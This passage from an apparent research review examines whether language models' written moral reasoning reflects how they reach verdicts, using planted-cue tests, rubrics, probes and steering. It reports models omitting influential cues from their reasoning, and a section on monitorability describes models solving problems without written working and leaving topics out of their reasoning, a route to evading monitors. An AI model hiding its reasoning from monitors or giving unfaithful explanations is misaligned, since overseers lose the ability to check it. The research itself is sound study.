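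At least one version of the test, in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), includes moral cases. It covers 12 models and takes these cases from Scruples, a collection of real-life moral anecdotes. A suggestion added to each case pushes the model towards the wrong verdict. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer and has to detect the suggestion's influence. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires an explicit mention, because a monitor can notice a strained argument even if the suggestion never appears in it.

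The difference partly explains why results of this kind seem more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposed this family of tests, found that a monitor could usually, but not always, detect the property being tested for in the leading models. Longer reasoning tended to make detection easier, and monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those with access only to the model's actions.

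### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes two that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. In early answering, the researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning and asks for an immediate answer. In step removal, the researcher deletes a step and lets the model continue. If a model picks Patient A in 95 of 100 runs with its full reasoning and in 94 with none, the reasoning had almost no effect on the choice. If it picks Patient A in only 60 runs without reasoning, the reasoning had some influence on the choice.

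A model's written reasoning may be accurate even if it had no effect on the model's choice. For example, a model might use the ages of the people involved to make its choice while processing the question, and only then write about their ages. If changing the ages changed the choice, that would confirm that the ages mattered, as the model wrote.

Chiu ran the most drastic version of this test, replacing the models' reasoning altogether, on moral dilemmas. Experts had written arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 cases, and the experiment substituted one of these arguments for the reasoning of three models. Depending on the model, the choice changed in 1.3% to 9.6% of cases when the argument supported the action the model had already chosen, and in 80.7% to 92.3% when it supported the other action.

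These large effects show that models don't ignore what is written in their chain of thought. Chiu concludes that the chain of thought is probably faithful in this setting, which goes too far. A model that reads 500 one-sided words in place of its own reasoning can be expected to end on the same side. The experiment doesn't show what shapes a model's own reasoning, and the planted cues distort answers by influencing that reasoning. Suppose the surgeon's remark tilts a model towards Patient B, and the model then writes three sentences about B's dependants that determine its verdict. Deleting those sentences would change the answer, so the reasoning was a cause, but it was still unfaithful because it left out the surgeon's remark.

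Signs of careful thought in a model's written reasoning don't show that its verdict is stable. In their study of Reddit quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for passages in which a reasoning model checked its own work. When it did so under all three ways of asking for the verdict, the three verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did no checking. They describe one model, QwQ-32B, as cycling through the alternatives, repeatedly writing "but wait", and never settling. Hard cases probably invite both more checking and more disagreement, so the checking need not have caused the instability, but it evidently didn't eliminate it.

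### Kohlberg's stages

The studies so far compare reasoning with verdicts one case at a time. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a scale from developmental psychology to assess the general character of models' reasons.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug if that is the only way to save his dying wife. He sorted the reasons they gave into six stages on three levels. Pre-conventional reasons concern punishment (stage 1) or self-interest (stage 2). Conventional reasons appeal to what other people expect (stage 3) or to rules and law (stage 4). Post-conventional reasons appeal to abstract principles, such as a social contract that everyone could accept (stage 5) or universal ethics (stage 6). Most adults reason mainly at stage 4.

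Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley, an overloaded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They asked either plainly or with an instruction to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses. AI models assigned the responses to stages.

| Stage | Model responses | Typical human share |
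|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for people. Model size made little difference. Averages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00 across models, and even the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average varied only from 5.20 to 5.61 depending on how the question was asked.

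The study also compared the stage of each model's reasons with the action it chose. Some models regularly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better, a mismatch that Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and narrowest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

### Is it moral ventriloquism?

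Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism". On this reading, training rewards models for sounding like mature moral thinkers, so they learn the vocabulary of rights and dignity without the reasoning it normally expresses. This is plausible, since human raters do tend to prefer such answers, but the evidence is weaker than the name suggests. If the explanation is right, readers can learn little about a model's choice from how polished its argument is, and equally polished arguments could hide a gradual change in its verdicts.

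Kasat and colleagues admit that their approach has a circularity problem, because the top of Kohlberg's scale closely resembles what developers train models to produce. The graders were also models trained this way. Three of them (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) gave similar average scores, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they may still have disagreed on individual responses, and no human graders checked their scores.

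The dilemmas are also famous. Kohlberg himself used the Heinz dilemma, and pretraining data must contain many sample answers to it, so a high score may partly reflect recall. A new case set in a hospital's billing department would be harder to answer from memory.

Psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory, and the paper's human baseline comes partly from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked whom a self-driving car should spare. The survey recorded people's choices, not the reasons that Kohlberg's stages describe. The paper is also inconsistent about how far the models diverge from this baseline. Its divergence scores range from 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but every model scores above 0.60 in another.

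Kasat and colleagues emphasize that the stages hardly varied from dilemma to dilemma, and they infer that the models do not respond to the particular problem. But nearly every response scored 5 or 6, so the scores had little room to vary. An answer about a patient's right to the truth and an answer about keeping promises can both score 5 without sharing an argument. A single label per response also cannot show a shift between ethical theories within that response.

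The paper's comparison with Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, gives the hypothesis little support. The model used a sparser moral vocabulary, as the hypothesis predicts. The paper also reports lower stage scores for it, but its average in the appendix is 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22.

Decoupling is the most interesting finding because it concerns how well a model's stated reasons fit its choices. Across all the models, though, the fit was fairly good, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other). Kohlberg's stages also classify reasons rather than choices. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights, so calling the refusal itself a lower-stage choice takes an extra assumption. The study shows that these models discuss moral dilemmas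 in a strikingly uniform, high-minded way. It gives some reason to suspect that certain models' choices can fail to match their stated reasons, but very little evidence about what happens when they do.

Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test themselves: pairs of dilemmas in which the grand-sounding answer goes with the wrong action.

### Grading the reasoning as an argument

*MoReBench* instead judges reasoning against criteria written by experts. Chiu's team recruited 53 experts, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to specify what good reasoning about each case should include or avoid. The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. In some dilemmas, a person seeks advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent has to act, for example by deciding whether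 to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a critical flaw) to +3 (critically important). Reasoning satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding the flaw it describes. The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria, ignoring signs. In an invented rubric with weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3, reasoning that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the flaw scores (3 + 1 + 3)/9, or 78%. An AI judge decides whether each criterion is met, and on a sample of 100 cases it matched a human expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did.

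The benchmark grades the reasoning before the answer and the answer itself separately. These are the average shares of criteria that 14 models satisfied:

| Kind of criterion | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies what matters | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Weighs considerations logically | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |

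Models were best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. In one case about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini identified that relying on a tutor could weaken students' own thinking and so hurt them in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed this. Scores on the benchmark were almost unrelated to scores in mathematics or programming.

The low scores for reasoning are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they seem. For closed models, the "reasoning" is often a summary that the developer supplies in place of the original text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 for its reasoning and 74.3 for its answers, and a thin summary would produce that kind of gap. In a check on 30 cases, two sets of high-quality expert essays that argued for opposite actions scored 53% and 55%, so the rubric evidently doesn't favour one conclusion. The models' reasoning also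 averaged 55%, so a score in the fifties doesn't by itself show that a model reasons badly.

A model's ranking can also depend on whether the score accounts for length. Chiu reports a second score that penalises long texts, and Claude Opus 4.1, whose reasoning scored well below average on the first measure, ranks first on the second.

Zhu and Lazar object that the experts' task was to list everything worth considering, while the models' task was to write an analysis. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, the models' rubrics covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had listed. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be, and rewriting those rubrics raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average. These results are strong evidence that a consideration missing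 from a model's answer isn't necessarily missing from its knowledge. They are weaker evidence of good judgement, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and because, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, weighing considerations is harder than listing them.

Rubrics grade only what a model writes, so neither side of this dispute can show a hospital why a model chose a particular patient. Chiu found that models with better reasoning tended to give better answers, with a correlation of 0.47, but only in the scores adjusted for length. With 14 models, that could be chance (p = 0.08). Good reasoning and good answers would also go together if some models simply write better.

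### Models with and without extended reasoning

If written reasoning helps determine a model's verdicts, switching it on should change them. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, compared reasoning models with default ones on 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, from an online collection where the public votes. Each of the 14 models answered every problem under ten ethical framings, such as utilitarianism or family loyalty, for a total of 3,780 answers. Reasoning models were more decisive and gave better-structured justifications, but their choices were not always closer to the public's.

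Three of the models appear in the study's table of choices both with and without reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. Their choices in the two modes differed in three of the 27 scenarios for Gemini 2.5, five for Claude Sonnet 4 and seven for Qwen 3. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which the study can't measure because it collected only one answer for each combination of model, scenario and framing.

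In 11 of the scenarios, every model listed made the same choice, whether or not it reasoned at length first. For instance, all of them would sacrifice themselves to save five people, a choice that 62% of public votes rejected. In these cases, whatever the models' training had in common evidently mattered more than whether they reasoned.

The study's prompt asked for the answer first, so the justifications can't explain the models' choices. Any reasoning that affected a choice came before it, in text that the explanation field doesn't contain.

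### How much visible reasoning still reveals

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By the end of the year, the prospects for monitoring models' reasoning looked worse.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. On 2 December 2026, it announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

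One of these properties is the need to write things down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

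*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, follows the same two abilities through the stages of a model's development: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues likewise expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

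They call the two abilities imperfect proxies, and other evidence supports this. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relation between control over the reasoning and the monitor's success varied with the kind of control and the test. A model that can omit something also may not do so unasked.

The first trend probably matters more for moral verdicts. The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning was always least reassuring for short dilemmas, and it weakens further as models do more without writing. The time a student needs for competition mathematics doesn't measure the difficulty of a moral choice. Still, a model that can do mathematics that would take a good student 40 minutes, without writing anything down, is unlikely to need a page of text to choose between two patients, and what it writes may have little to do with the choice.

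### People rationalise too

People often reply that human reasons are no better. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued since 2001 that people mostly reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Those who make this reply see no reason to disqualify a model for something we accept in a surgeon.

The reply is a fair defence of the models' competence. An experienced nurse may respond to the right features of a case but explain herself badly. Similarly, a model whose written reasoning is unfaithful may still be morally competent, but nobody can establish that by reading its reasoning.

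The reply is less helpful to anyone who has to rely on the explanations. A hospital relies on a surgeon's training and record as well as the reasons she gives, and her colleagues can later remind her of what she said. Surgeons also overlook different things, so their mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a factor that one model leaves out of its written reasoning may influence its decisions in every case it handles.

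Readers also have trouble noticing what is missing from written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people examined moral reasoning containing planted errors. They caught contradictions and invented facts more reliably than omissions, and their trust in the reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found a mistake. When the verdict differed from the benchmark's answer, they reported more errors, even in reasoning that had none. The planted-cue tests keep finding omissions, and a doctor who already favours Patient B has little reason to check whether the reasoning mentions the surgeon's remark.

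## Measuring internal activity during moral judgement

A factor that a model leaves out of its written reasoning may still show up in its internal activations. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can record them, but interpreting them is harder. Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers for every token at every layer, and none is labelled with a concept like "age" or "fairness". Researchers therefore either train a classifier to find a chosen piece of information in the activations or rely on automatically generated descriptions of what each unit in the network responds to.

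### How to build a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio (2017) with an influential early version.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at layer 20 contain information about which of two kidney patients is younger. She runs the model on 1,000 pairs of patients and saves the layer-20 activations for the last token of each question. She then fits the probe to 700 of the pairs. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "Patient A is younger" if the total is above zero:

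*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h*s are the activations, and fitting means choosing the *w*s and *b* that best reproduce the known answers. If there are only two activations, 0.6 and 0.9, with weights of 2 and −1 and a *b* of zero, the total is (2 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the probe predicts that Patient A is younger.

The researcher then tests the probe on the other 300 pairs. These should contain new patients, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the ones it was fitted to. The researcher also needs to compare the probe's accuracy with a baseline. If Patient A is younger in 80% of the test pairs, always answering "A" scores 80%, so a probe score of 83% is only a small improvement. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network the information is easiest to find.

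Probes for moral content work the same way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used 96 probes per model, one for each of the six moral foundations at each of 16 layers. Each probe had to distinguish sentences about one foundation, such as loyalty and betrayal, from matched neutral sentences. Without this matching, a probe could succeed by detecting that the moral sentences were longer or mentioned more people.

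Researchers keep probes simple because, according to the survey, a more powerful classifier may itself learn to do the task. If the activations only recorded the digits of both ages, for example, such a classifier could learn to compare them, and its success wouldn't show whether the model had made the comparison. However, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

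### Information that the model never uses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network where a perfectly accurate probe is misleading. The network takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Its output is the second value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers the sum of 2 and 3 every time. But changing that 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9, because the output doesn't depend on the first value.

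The same can happen in a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. A probe might identify the heavier drinker in 99% of pairs even if the model always gives the kidney to whoever is mentioned first.

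*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained separate linear probes on duty, consequences, character, justice and common-sense morality. It argues that if such a probe succeeds, the model already holds the concepts in a form "usable for generation". But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses those concepts when it generates an answer. The study also sets a stricter requirement, that disagreement between the probes should predict when the model's answers are inconsistent. Even if this requirement is met, the disagreement may not cause the inconsistency, because a confusing case could produce both.

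### Ethical theories from one step to the next

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, combined probes with an analysis of written reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 short moral scenarios from three benchmarks and asked them to reason in exactly four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories.

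Three of the theories were Kant's, Bentham's and Aristotle's. The fourth, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, judges an act by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The fifth, David Gauthier's contractarianism, derives morality from the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

The theory with the most points counts as dominant for that step. The framework drift rate is the share of moves between consecutive steps in which the dominant theory changes:

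FDR = (number of changes) / (*n* − 1)

With four steps, *n* is 4 and there are three moves. In one scenario, someone asks for help picking up the towels on the bathroom floor, and the other person replies that there aren't any. GPT-5 judged this excuse acceptable, and its four steps received these points:

| Step | Kant | Bentham | Aristotle | Scanlon | Gauthier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **35** | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
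| 2 | 25 | **30** | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 20 | **35** | 10 |
| 4 | **30** | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The dominant theory changes in all three moves, from Kant to Bentham to Scanlon and back to Kant, so the drift rate is 3/3, or 1. This result depends on narrow margins. If GPT-OSS-120B had given Kant three more points and Bentham three fewer in the second step, Kant would have led there too, and the rate would have been 2/3.

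The average drift rate across all answers ranged from 55.4% (Qwen) to 57.7% (GPT-5). Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept one dominant theory throughout. In all three models, Bentham's theory led at the third step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for several perspectives may itself lead the models to compare costs and benefits.

These figures probably overstate how much the models' reasoning changes. The leading theory received a median of only 35 points out of 100, so many of the changes are small shifts in a mixture of theories. Ties can also hide changes. In one GPT-5 answer that the paper presents as stable, Kant and Bentham had equal scores in three of the four steps, and the answer counts as stable only because Kant won each tie.

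The researchers checked the scoring against three human annotators and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means the scores have identical proportions. This measure is too coarse to validate the drift rate. If one rater gives the five theories 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 points and another swaps the first two scores, their similarity is 0.96 even though they name different dominant theories. The annotators also judged 94.4% of a sample of changes to be logically justified, whereas GPT-OSS-120B rated almost no changes as justified. Its average justification score was about 0.19, and nearly all of that came from answers with no change, which automatically scored 1.

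### Does mixing theories help?

One might expect a model to do better if it stuck to a single theory. Huang and colleagues tested this with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios. They varied whether the model had to reason in steps and whether it could choose its theories or had to use an assigned one. These are the shares of answers that matched the benchmarks' labels:

| | Free choice of theory | One assigned theory |
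|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Reasoning in steps helped by 7 points when the model could choose which theory to use, but did not help when the model was assigned one. About 96% of the restricted answers mainly used the assigned theory, so the assignment worked.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when they combine several perspectives in an organised way. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the figures for an assigned theory are averages over all five theories, including ones that may suit a scenario badly, and a model with a free choice can avoid those. To separate the benefit of mixing theories from the benefit of choosing well, the researchers would have to hold each model to the theory it would have picked for that scenario. When models chose freely, answers that kept one theory matched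 the labels slightly more often than answers that changed theory at every step (63.8% against 61.8%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where the theories can be found

For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each step. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict how GPT-OSS-120B had divided its 100 points. They used 350 scenarios to fit the probes, 75 to decide when to stop fitting, and 75 to test them.

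They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

KL = Σ *y*ₖ log(*y*ₖ/*ŷ*ₖ)

Here *y*ₖ is the share of points that theory *k* received and *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted share. For the first step of the towel answer, predicting 20 points for every theory would give an error of 0.11. The baseline that was hardest to beat used only the step number, not the activations.

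| Model | Best layer | Probe's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 of 81 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 81 | 0.137 | 0.165 | 16.8% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the mixture of theories. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers gave nearly the same error, so layer 63 should not be treated as the single location of ethical judgement. A probe fitted to one model did worse than the baseline on the other, so each new model needs its own probes.

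The activations are measured at the last token of a step, when the model has already written the words that GPT-OSS-120B scored. If the step contains the phrase "one has a duty to avoid imposing risks on neighbours", a probe could succeed by detecting the word "duty". The reported baselines don't include a classifier that uses only the words, so it is unclear whether the activations add any information beyond the text. Probing before the model starts to write would be more informative.

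### Persuasion and steering

Huang and colleagues also tested whether answers that drift between theories are easier to overturn. They took 20 answers that kept to one theory and 20 that drifted, and challenged each with three kinds of argument. The model reported changing its judgement after 88.3% of the challenges to drifting answers and 68.3% of the challenges to steady ones.

| Kind of argument | Steady answers | Drifting answers |
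|---|---|---|
| Better consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Expert authority | 95% | 100% |
| Appeal to suffering | 70% | 85% |

Most of the difference comes from the argument about consequences. Citing an invented panel of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford changed nearly every answer, whether or not it had been steady, which is more worrying than the difference between the two groups. The statistical test (p = 0.015) treats the 120 challenges as independent, although each answer faced three of them, so the evidence for a link is weaker than it looks. The count also includes judgements that the model only modified.

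Finally, the researchers tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it writes. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations of drifting answers from those of steady ones, and added it at each model's best probe layer. They then compared how often steady and drifting answers matched the benchmark labels. With steering, the lead of steady answers grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama they went from 1.3 points ahead to 0.2 points behind.

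Neither change can safely be attributed to steering, because the researchers ran the steered models compressed to 4-bit numbers to save memory, but had no results from the compressed models without steering. Llama's results also don't follow the strength of the steering, since weaker steering produced a larger disadvantage of 4.1 points.

A separate calculation on stored activations suggested that steering would reduce drift most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where probes worked best. The models generated no new text in this test, and Llama's estimated reduction of 6.7% amounted to about two changed steps across 30 answers. The result is weak evidence that the layer where information is easiest to find may not be the best place to change it.

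### Descriptions of individual neurons

A probe can only find what the researcher has decided to look for. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead listed the neurons that were unusually active while a small model answered 54 moral prompts, and checked what those neurons normally respond to. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and produces one number per token.

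The descriptions came from the interpretability platform Transluce, which generates them automatically. For each neuron, the platform collects the passages that activate it most strongly. A language model trained for the task proposes several descriptions of what those passages have in common. A second model, the simulator, then predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and the platform keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions.

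Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a list that included "moral", "fairness", "harm" and "duty", but excluded 88 neurons as false matches. They ranked the neurons by how active each one was relative to its own extreme values. Of the 54 prompts, 31 were versions of the trolley problem that varied either how the trolley was diverted or who the people were. The others were classic dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios.

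About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related for each kind of prompt, but their ranking varied more. The first ethics-related neuron had a median position of 3 in the trolley cases and 9 in the other prompts. In the trolley cases, ethics-related neurons made up about 20% of the top ten.

The 5% is hard to interpret because the study had no non-moral prompts, which might have given the same figure. The ranking depends heavily on one neuron, whose description includes "ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism, and action choices". This neuron was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When the researchers relabelled it as unrelated to ethics, the median positions dropped from 3 to 6 and 7, and the share in the top ten fell to about twice the overall share.

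### Why the descriptions can mislead

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a short description may cover only one of them. Groups of neurons with sports-related descriptions were among the ten largest groups for eight of the 17 dilemmas and general questions, including some that had nothing to do with sports. These neurons may respond to competition or strategy more broadly, or to something nobody has identified.

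Some neurons probably respond to the wording of a case rather than its moral content. The trolley problem activated a group of neurons described in terms of restraint and bondage, perhaps because the victims are tied up. A neuron described as responding to pulling a lever ranked high in seven of the 16 prompts that varied the victims' identity, all of which mention a lever, but in only one of the 15 that varied the mechanism.

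The word list also introduces errors. One neuron matched because its description mentioned "values", although it responds to words such as "location" and "system". The researchers caught that error, but no independent human coders checked the final labels. The list can miss neurons that carry morally important information if their descriptions contain no moral words. In the kidney case, a neuron that tracks the patients' ages would count as unrelated to ethics.

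Moral vocabulary in the prompt doesn't reliably make ethics-related neurons rank highly either. The first such neuron came 78th when the model had to rank the moral foundations, but second when it was asked about the role of the United States in the world. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harming identifiable people matters more than moral words do, but they note that the result for the United States question doesn't fit this explanation. The platform also combined activity from the prompt with activity from the model's answer, so a high-ranking neuron may have responded to moral language in the answer.

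### What an audit can measure

Dasdan and colleagues separate four targets for an audit of this kind:

| Target | Question | Result for Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of the listed neurons is ethics-related? | About 5% |
| Ranking | How high on the list are they? | First one at position 3 in trolley cases, 9 in others (medians) |
| Behaviour | What does the model recommend? | 19 trolley answers for intervening, 1 against, 11 undecided |
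| Causal contribution | Would changing these neurons change the verdict? | No measurement |

The model did not always favour saving the larger number of people. It recommended intervening in 11 of the 15 cases that varied the mechanism, and in 8 of the 16 that varied the people's identities. In 7 of those 16 it gave no definite recommendation, and in the remaining case, with five wealthy people on one track and a homeless person on the other, it chose to do nothing. Its stated confidence averaged 8.3 out of 10 in the first set of cases and 7.8 in the second.

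The model gave only one answer per prompt, so nobody can tell how much of this variation is noise. The standard lever dilemma happened to appear in two of the sets with the same wording, and only six of the ten highest-ranked neurons matched, which hints that some of the variation is noise. The verdicts and neuron lists also came from separate runs, so the data can't show whether the model was more likely to intervene when ethics-related neurons ranked higher.

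Dasdan and colleagues propose passing or failing a model on the fourth target. Their criterion, mechanistic alignment, requires that the parts of the network carrying morally relevant information cause the verdict, and still do so when irrelevant wording changes. This is close to moral competence, but is tested inside the network. Neurons for medicine or arithmetic could meet the criterion even when a high-ranking neuron with "ethics" in its description does not.

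An experiment on factual statements suggests how much the first three targets can differ from the fourth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

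Fewer than one feature would be expected on both lists by chance, so the probe did point to some of the features that mattered, along with many that hardly did. Similarly, a probe that finds the patients' ages at layer 20 shows a hospital where that information is, and so where to intervene, but not whether it decides who gets the kidney. To learn that, someone has to change the information inside the network and see whether the model picks the other patient.

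## Intervening on internal activity to test causes

When a model is choosing between two patients, a researcher can alter its internal representation of their ages partway through a run and let the later layers finish the calculation. The prompt stays the same, so if the model picks the other patient, the edit caused the change. It can still be unclear what the researcher altered, because one edit often changes several things at once and can put the network into a state that no real prompt produces.

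### Steering, ablation and patching

Suppose a layer has only two activations per token, and in one case they are *h* = (0.6, 0.9). The activations average (1.5, 0.5) over many texts in which Patient A is younger and (−0.5, 1.5) over many in which Patient B is younger. The difference between these averages is *v* = (2, −1).

Steering adds a multiple of *v* to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

With α = −0.5, the activations become (−0.4, 1.4), close to the average for texts in which Patient B is younger. With α = −5, they become (−9.4, 5.9), which resembles neither group.

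Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*h*·*v*)/(*v*·*v*)]*v*

Here *h*·*v* is (0.6 × 2) − (0.9 × 1) = 0.3 and *v*·*v* is 5, so the result is (0.48, 0.96). If the researcher does this in every case, this direction no longer gives later layers any information about who is younger. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron by setting its activation to zero.

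Patching replaces the activations with those from another run:

*h*′ = *h*(other run)

The researcher might swap the patients' ages, run the model again, and copy the new activations, say (−0.3, 1.6), into the original run. If the model then makes the same choice as in the swapped run, the effect of age passes through this layer at this token. The copied activations can also come from a second model with the same architecture, such as the version before fine-tuning.

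A steering vector of fixed length can be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because the typical size of activations varies widely between models. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), a study of moral choices, therefore sets the vector's length as a percentage of that typical size. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) puts steering to practical use, controlling how much a verdict depends on details such as whether the hostages in a dilemma are strangers or "your family".

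### Sparse autoencoders

The vector *v* depends on the researcher choosing a concept and collecting texts about it. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a second network that translates a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, and then translates the features back:

*z* = σ(*x*W₁ + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *z*W₂ + *b*₂

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s so that the reconstruction *x̂* is close to *x* while keeping few features active. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 activations into about 131,000 features, of which about 64 are active for any token.

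Each row of W₂ is one feature's direction in the original activations. If a token's activations are roughly three times one feature's direction plus twice another's, *z* has a 3, a 2 and zeros everywhere else. A researcher can then raise the 2 to 6, or set it to zero, without changing the other values. This is harder with neurons because the same neuron responds to unrelated things.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a set of probes with unknown labels. Researchers usually name its features, as they name neurons, after the texts that activate them most.

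### Steering the moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest use of these methods on moral content. It applies the five-part version of Moral Foundations Theory to 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Seven were base models, which have had only pretraining, and seven were their fine-tuned versions.

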